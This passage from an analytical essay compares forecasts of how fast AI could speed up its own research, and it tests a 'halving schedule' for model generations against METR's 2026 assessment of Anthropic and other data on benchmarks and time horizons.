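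The two comparisons with the scenario measure different things. The estimate of 70 to 90 per cent combines many predictions, including some about public attention to AI, while the five-month lead concerns only how much AI speeds up progress. The five-month lead also relies heavily on one report about one company. Mother Jones points out in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that outsiders mostly can't check the report because of Anthropic's redactions. Thezvi thinks the update goes in the right direction but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent.

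Other data suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* would predict. The two findings are compatible if AI speeds up research mainly by helping people, since an agent can be useful without finishing long tasks alone.

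All these revisions concern when AI will take over research. They do not directly change how long a generation would take afterwards.

### What the AI Futures Model assumes about training

The AI Futures Model first simulates AI automating coding, then *research taste*, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments to pursue. After that, AI with better taste than any person speeds up research further.

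The predicted date for full automation of coding originally depended on METR's time horizon and on whether that horizon would grow faster than exponentially. This dependence was a weakness: Kwa calculated that a single parameter for faster-than-exponential growth could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

The mid-2026 version, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), adds two other ways to estimate the date. The forecasters prefer the one based on the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from this factor to get the speed that AI adds, and assume that the added speed doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present factor of 2, a doubling time of five months and a factor of 20 at full automation. With these inputs, the factor rises from 2 to 3, 5, 9 and 17 at five-month intervals and reaches 20 after about 21 months, in the spring of 2028.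 In the full model the doubling time shrinks instead of staying fixed, but growth is still roughly exponential until coding is almost fully automated.

The same update also made the model simulate the training of the leading AI, a change that matters more for generation time. Earlier versions let software improvements take effect without a new training run, so the change makes very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the three forecasters also worries about delays that nobody has thought of, so in a quarter of his simulations he requires at least six months between the full automation of coding and AI that can match top experts at almost everything. That minimum applies to the whole transition, so several generations could still fit into it.

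When a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had changed their forecast, the forecasters said it had not, because they already expected "a series of ever-more-powerful models arriving every few months". This is the closest they came to stating an interval, and they did not say whether it would shrink to weeks.

### Forethought's simulation and its ceiling

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models AI progress from the point when AI has fully automated AI research. In the model, 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast replace each human researcher, so research labour rises 900-fold. The supply of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses for safety checks.

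Three inputs largely determine what happens next.

- **The initial speed-up** is how much faster software improves once AI takes over. The range is 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to research, r,** have a median of 1.2, just above the threshold for acceleration.
- **The distance to the limits** is how much more efficient software can become before further improvement is impossible. The range is 6 to 16 factors of ten.

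The speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold rise in labour because experiments still need chips. Some of the evidence for the speed-up comes from a survey of five AI researchers. Their answers averaged a fivefold speed-up for AI progress as a whole, which implies tenfold for software. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the average rose to 14-fold. The distance to the limits is even less certain, and Forethought says that estimating it involves a fair amount of guesswork.

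In the simulation, software efficiency doubles again and again, and each doubling takes

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1)).

Here p is lower when parallel researchers duplicate one another's work or lack chips for experiments. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and the next doubling is faster. The simulation represents the limits by subtracting the same amount from r after every doubling, so that r reaches 0 at the ceiling.

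Suppose the initial speed-up is 8, r starts at 1.2, the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude (about 33 doublings) away, and p is 0.3, a value chosen for illustration. Forethought assumes that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, so with an eightfold speed-up the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days.

| Doublings completed | r | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
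| 0 | 1.2 | 11 days |
| 6 | 0.98 | 10 days |
| 11 | 0.8 | 11 days |
| 20 | 0.47 | about a month |
| 25 | 0.29 | about 5 months |
| 33 | 0 | never |

The acceleration ends as soon as r falls below 1, long before software gets near the ceiling. This happens after a sixth of the doublings if r starts at 1.2, after half if it starts at 2, and after nearly three quarters if it starts at 3.6, the top of Forethought's range. In the example, the doubling time drops by about a tenth and then grows, so it never halves.

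Progress is still very fast, with about 22 doublings in the first year, which would have taken five and a half years at the old pace. Forethought counts that as nearly three years of overall AI progress, because it assumes that software has recently provided only half of the total. Almost all of the gain comes from the eightfold jump at the start. If software had kept improving at eight times the old pace, the year would have brought four years of overall progress, so the approaching ceiling slows progress more than the feedback speeds it up.

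Forethought ran the simulation many times, drawing inputs from their full ranges, to estimate the probability that a given amount of progress would happen within a short period.

| Progress at the recent overall pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

Fitting ten years of progress into one year requires software to start more than ten factors of ten below its limits, and returns to stay high until it is close to them. Fitting thirty years into one would require about 30 factors of ten, or a completely new approach to AI. These conclusions also hold in a variant that allows for retraining. By a rough calculation in the paper, the simulation gives about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

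The exact probabilities deserve little weight, as the paper warns. Subtracting a fixed amount from r at every doubling is a convenient assumption, but real returns could hold up for longer or collapse sooner. The simulation also leaves out growth in the number of chips, which would add to progress.

### Kwa's model without full automation

Kwa wanted a simpler and more cautious model than the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. His has eight. He describes it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published in February. The main equation is

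dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β).

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β again allows for ideas getting harder to find.

People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI automates half the tasks, people can put twice as much labour into each remaining task, and if it automates 99 per cent, they can put in 100 times as much. But α is small in Kwa's model, between about 0.1 and 0.35, so even 100 times the labour makes research only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast. Growth in compute contributes more to research output than growth in labour does.

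The automated share of research rises with software efficiency and compute along an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100 per cent. Once AI does most of the research, halving the remaining human share requires a 3-fold to 18-fold gain in software efficiency and compute combined.

Kwa's median date for 99 per cent automation is in 2032. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high and software is at least a thousand times as efficient in most simulations. But software efficiency grows more slowly than exponentially, and the model's assumptions rule out faster-than-exponential growth unless the number of people or chips grows that fast. The model therefore predicts an enormous change in AI without doubling times that keep getting shorter. Its forecast could be too slow because it leaves out the possibility of superhuman research taste.

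METR's *Notes* (2026), a list of its informal research posts, contained no revision of the model by mid-November. Kwa had assumed that AI made staff 1.33 to 2 times as productive in January 2026, and in July he put the figure at about 2.5. With a starting value of 2 and a middling rate of automation, the model would reach 2.5 in about five months, so his July estimate roughly fits the faster end of the forecast.

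### Years of progress in one year

*From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), popularised the idea of compressing years of AI progress into one. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, predicted that automated researchers would make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He put algorithmic improvement at about threefold a year, so a decade's progress would be a gain of 100,000-fold or more. He imagined the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, a roughly millionfold increase in effort, but assumed that a shortage of chips would limit the speed-up to tenfold.

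Aschenbrenner expected the last tasks to take a year or two to automate, so that the tenfold speed-up would come by 2028. He thought the strongest objection came from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why, if extra research effort is so valuable, tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories.

The forecasts differ most in how they treat the loop itself.

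| Forecast | Separate generations? | Minimum generation time? | What ends the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | No | No | Diminishing returns and limits on algorithms |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Named systems, but daily updates | No | Diminishing returns and physical limits |
| AI Futures Model, mid-2026 version | Simulates training of the leading model | No fixed minimum, but training takes time | Physical limits of intelligence |
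| Forethought, 2025 | No, only doublings of software efficiency | Not in the main version | Returns fall as software nears a ceiling |
| Kwa, 2026 | No | No | Human tasks remain and ideas get harder to find |

None of these forecasting models derives a halving schedule, and compressing years of progress into one year doesn't require one. Suppose a generation used to take 8 months, so three years of progress took four and a half generations. A company could fit the same progress into one year if each generation took a steady 2.7 months. It could also release two six-month generations, each with a bit more than twice the usual gain.

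The halving schedule would fall short of three years of progress in the first year. If every generation brings the usual 8 months' worth of progress, the first year would bring only 16 months' worth, from two generations that took 8 and 4 months. The company would not reach three years of progress until the sixteenth month, just before the schedule reaches its 16-month limit.

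## How much progress has accelerated so far

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. Its assessment of the company, published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far on how much AI is speeding up AI progress. People were still directing the research, so the estimate covers the period before full automation.

### What METR found at Anthropic

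METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to the excerpts thezvi quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR's most precise result comes from AECI, Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to METR, the past year's benchmark progress roughly equals the progress between October 2023 and October 2025 (quoted in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*).

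Overall, most of the METR staff on the project think that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Bigger training runs may still have contributed to progress, as they did before October 2025, but compute growth can explain an acceleration only if that growth also speeds up.

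METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, that share would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without AI. METR calls the 80 per cent very uncertain and thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. The interviews and staff surveys are consistent with a doubling caused by AI, but METR considers the informal Slack polls very weak evidence.

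METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute for the next 12 months, so it concluded there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It has little confidence in this part of the assessment.

Outsiders can check very little of this because Anthropic redacted parts of the report, which was originally about 100 pages long. METR could still publish its conclusions and state which of them depended on hidden evidence. Even publishing everything might not have settled the matter. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch published in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put the evidence together, and METR's own team disagreed about some of it.

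The conclusion is worth taking seriously partly because METR's staff had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, since research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa used for research speed, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

### What "twice as fast" means

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the company counts progress as having doubled in speed when one year brings as much of it as two years would have at the baseline rate.

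Suppose that in a normal year a company triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. Its *effective compute*, the amount it would have needed with the old algorithms, then rises 9-fold. A year at double speed would bring two 9-fold rises, or 81-fold in total. Doubling the speed therefore squares the yearly gain rather than raising it from 9-fold to 18-fold.

Doubling the pace of progress is different from making researchers twice as productive, since doubling an input doesn't necessarily double the pace. The doubling is also specific to AECI. No known scale of AI capability has points that always represent the same amount of improvement, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*.

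The threshold also requires that the doubling plausibly be due in large part to AI automating research, so that continued progress could lead to further acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, based on METR's report and the company's policy. In its August risk report, Anthropic had said it was below the threshold. According to Benzinga (2026), the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It had also become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further gains.

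After METR's report appeared, McCandlish promised in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that Anthropic would provide its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy. Google DeepMind's equivalent threshold requires only that a model has been used to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and includes no number.

### From one surprising model to a trend

The first sign of acceleration on AECI was Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic fitted one straight line to its models' earlier scores and another to their later ones. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.28 times as steep as the first, depending on which earlier model Anthropic chose as the point where the lines meet, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Mythos Preview's system card (the technical report that accompanies a launch).

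The range is so wide because the bend comes from a single model, and the estimated speedup depends on how many months that model's jump is spread over. Anthropic's earlier scores had risen by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend. If the second line starts two months before Mythos Preview, the old trend would have added 2.3 points in that time. The actual gain was 8.1 points, 3.6 times as much. If it starts six months before, the old trend would have added 6.8 points and the actual gain was 12.6, which is 1.9 times as much.

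Then Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, which scored only about one point above the old line. Opus 4.7 was a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so its score is little evidence of how fast the company's best models were improving, though some readers took it as a sign that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research. The score fits the idea that Mythos Preview did well partly because of its size. Opus 4.7 could also have come too early for Mythos Preview to have had much influence on it.

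Later estimates included more models.

| Source | Period | Estimated pace of AECI, relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview system card | April 2026 | 1.86 to 4.28 |
| Opus 5.5 system card | early autumn 2026 | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | autumn 2026 | about 1.7 |
| METR's assessment | November 2026 | 1.9 |

METR's estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku system card because it includes models that Anthropic had not released.

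The year's gains are too large to come from Mythos Preview alone. A single jump of 5.8 points, followed by a return to 13.6 points a year, would give 19.4 points in the year from October 2025. That is about 1.4 times the earlier pace, just below METR's 95 per cent interval. So Anthropic seems to have kept improving its models quickly after the jump.

### Why the estimate may be too high or too low

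AECI consists of tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade. Developers can most easily train models on such tasks, so AI may be improving more slowly on messier work. METR therefore limits its estimate to well-specified tasks.

The baseline may be the bigger problem. METR thinks Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look like an acceleration. If the normal rate was 20 per cent higher than the one METR used, the estimated speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

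Naam argues that much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. A company that is behind can improve faster until it catches up, because others have already shown what works. But Anthropic was itself one of the leaders by the second half of 2026, so catching up better explains the early part of the acceleration than the models it finished that autumn.

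He also cites Imas and Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs probably explains a good part of the speed-up, but don't settle what share was due to AI. Their view conflicts with METR's less than it seems to, because METR ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute, and a company can also hire more people, buy more data and run more experiments. METR saw data on some of these inputs and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but the public can't check its reasoning.

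The estimate may also be too low. The 1.9 figure is an average since October 2025, and METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. If the pace had climbed steadily from 1 in October 2025 and averaged 1.9 over the year, it would have reached 2.8 by October 2026. Automating more research tasks could push the pace higher than METR allowed for. Gains on AECI have sometimes understated how much more useful a model was in practice.

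The average of 1.9 could be too low, if the present pace is nearly 3, or too high, if it includes a temporary recovery from a slow period.

### What time horizons add

METR's time horizon covers more companies and a longer period. The standard version, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. The paper found that this length had doubled about every 7 months over the previous six years.

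In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to the test and removed some flawed ones. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the update, the new data showed horizons growing about tenfold a year, doubling about every three and a half months. Before 2024, they had grown about threefold a year.

The doubling time of this measure did roughly halve, but the post attributes this to companies rapidly increasing the compute they spent on reinforcement learning, not to AI doing research. Companies can't keep increasing reinforcement learning's share of their budgets once it is already sizeable, so the post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

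METR's chart can't show whether progress accelerated. Its last point is Claude Mythos in May 2026, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), and by then the best models could already complete most of the test's tasks. Todd says the longest task takes a person about 30 hours, so the test can barely distinguish a model with a 30-hour horizon from one with a 100-hour horizon.

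The estimates had become very imprecise before the chart ended. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than a year of progress even at the faster rate. Estimates this imprecise can't be used to tell whether the doubling time had fallen again, from three and a half months to under two. METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to find people to spend weeks on each one to learn how long it takes.

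METR gave its capabilities report of 20 November the title *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

Records of real work avoid some of these problems, and they show much shorter horizons. Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and that agents at Google do so on tasks that take about 9 minutes. Benchmarks would suggest lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task times on skilled outsiders, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three to four times.

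Naam also uses a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to a doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. If the rule holds for AECI too, the horizon would double every 4.4 months at Anthropic's earlier pace and every 2.3 months at its present pace. The real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete have lengthened much more slowly. Because OpenAI is a different company, this doesn't contradict METR's figure for Anthropic, but it gives reason to doubt that a doubled pace on AECI means a doubled pace in everything AI does.

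### Discoveries, and evidence from other companies

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested several possible trends on four measures of capability. The trends included a straight line and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a fixed date. For each trend, it fitted a curve to part of the historical data and checked how well that curve predicted the rest.

By April 2026, three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They improved two to three times as fast as other models had. The first reasoning models appeared in 2024, when AI was doing little of the research. A new training method can therefore double the pace of progress without any feedback loop, and such a change doesn't have to happen again.

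Another approach is to count the discoveries that AI helps people make. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR checked public records of discoveries for a change in trend around January 2026. It found that the discovery of security vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. Mathematical results had accelerated somewhat, though they are harder to count, and this finding predates the many AI-generated proofs of that autumn. METR found no dramatic acceleration in optimisations, which are faster ways of doing a known computation.

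Optimisations are probably the closest of the three to AI research, so their steady rate is evidence against a large speed-up. But METR could count only public discoveries, and AI companies have as strong a reason to keep a better training method secret as they have to publish a proof.

METR also ran a controlled test of AI at this kind of work, based on a contest to train NanoGPT as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder reports in *METR introduces a new metric* that METR gave six AI models the already optimised program and up to $10,000 each. The older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 made the program about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The test did not include Anthropic's larger Mythos models.

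OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much work its agents do. In August 2026, agents worked 3.1 days for every day a researcher worked, and the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company started counting in January 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company's compute had also grown substantially, so it is hard to tell how many of the extra experiments were due to agents.

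Google has published the success rates of its agents for only one period, which can't show a trend. Neither company has given outsiders the kind of access that METR had at Anthropic. So the estimate of a doubled pace applies to one company, and nobody knows whether it would hold for the others.

### Testing the halving schedule

Generation times at Anthropic are not public, so a test has to substitute a fixed gain on AECI for a generation. At 13.6 points a year, a gain of 9 points took about 8 months. At 1.9 times that pace, the same gain takes about 4.2 months, or between 2.9 and 5.3 months across METR's confidence interval.

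The fall from 8 months to about 4 is one halving, but the pace did not keep halving with each gain. At the new average pace, Anthropic made nearly three gains of this size in a year. On the halving schedule, three gains would have taken 4, 2 and 1 months, or 7 months in total.

Even if the halving began in October 2025, the first interval could be longer or shorter. The table shows four versions in which every generation adds 9 points. The pace is relative to the trend before October 2025.

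| First interval | Average pace over the first year | Pace in October 2026 | Series reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | no finite value | no finite value | June 2026 |
| 6 months | no finite value | no finite value | October 2026 |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 4.6 | December 2026 |
| 8 months | 1.3 | 2, then 4 | February 2027 |
| *METR's estimates* | *1.9 (1.5 to 2.8)* | *about 2 (1.3 to 3)* | |

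The first two versions are clearly wrong, since both would have produced infinitely many generations by October 2026.

The version with a 7-month interval fails, even though it matches the average exactly, because most of its progress comes at the end. Models would have improved at barely more than the old pace until May 2026, and by October the pace would have been 4.6, well above the highest figure METR found plausible. In reality, a large part of the gain came early, with Mythos Preview in April.

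The 8-month version comes closest to the pace METR found in October, but its yearly average is too low. For that version to hold, Anthropic's best model would also have to gain 9 points in October and November 2026 and another 9 in December, which is more in three months than the company used to gain in a year.

The evidence therefore rules out the strict schedule for most starting points in 2025, but it doesn't rule out further acceleration.

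### Whether the schedule has started yet

Someone who expects the halving schedule can reply that it hasn't begun, because it requires AI to do all the research and people still do an important part of it. OpenAI stressed in a September post that people set its research priorities, Fortune (2026) reports. Researchers at Anthropic saw only "signs of life" that AI might soon make major contributions to model training by itself, according to KSL.

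This is a fair reply, because a year of research led by people can't refute a claim about research done entirely by AI. For the same reason, the doubling at Anthropic isn't evidence for the schedule either. The pace can rise because AI is taking over a growing share of the work, and the past year's data hardly test whether it would keep rising once AI did all of it.

Acceleration matters even before research is fully automated. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's earlier risk report, METR criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI did all of it. METR later estimated that this had happened.

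The reply also postpones the test to an unknown date. Cunningham and colleagues note that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. If he is right, there is a 40 per cent chance that the schedule could not start before 2029.

### What pace in 2027 would support each view

Suppose AI takes over all the research at Anthropic on 1 January 2027, when a 9-point gain takes 4 months. The following patterns would support different conclusions.

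| Time for each further gain of 9 points | Pace relative to before October 2025 | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 months | 1 to 1.3 | Much of the acceleration was temporary |
| 4, 4, 4 months | steady at 2 | AI made research faster, but better models no longer add to its speed |
| 3.5, 2.8, 2.5, 2.2 months | rising steadily from 2 to 4 during the year | Progress keeps accelerating, but each interval is only 10 to 20 per cent shorter than the last |
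| 4, 2, 1, 0.5 months | 2, 4, 8, 16 | The halving schedule, with a limit at the start of September |

Halving and a steadily rising pace would be hard to tell apart at first. In both cases, Anthropic would make its second gain of 9 points in June or July. The third would follow about a month later with halving, but two and a half months later with a steady rise. A few good months in the spring of 2027 would therefore be weak evidence for halving. A pace of 8 or more by the summer would be much stronger evidence, especially if several models contributed to it.

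Most forecasters did not expect even a threefold acceleration. In METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and people with strong forecasting records were asked in August 2025 and gave a threefold acceleration an 8 to 20 per cent chance of happening before 2029. The study defined this by the growth of effective compute over two years, so a short burst at three times the old pace would not count.

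Slow progress in 2027 would be harder to interpret. Anthropic has already postponed its next flagship training run and introduced a waiting period before it uses new frontier models for capabilities research. If its scores then rise more slowly, the company may have chosen to slow down, and the scores alone would not show how fast AI could have progressed. AECI would also need much harder tests to measure a gain of 9 points every month.
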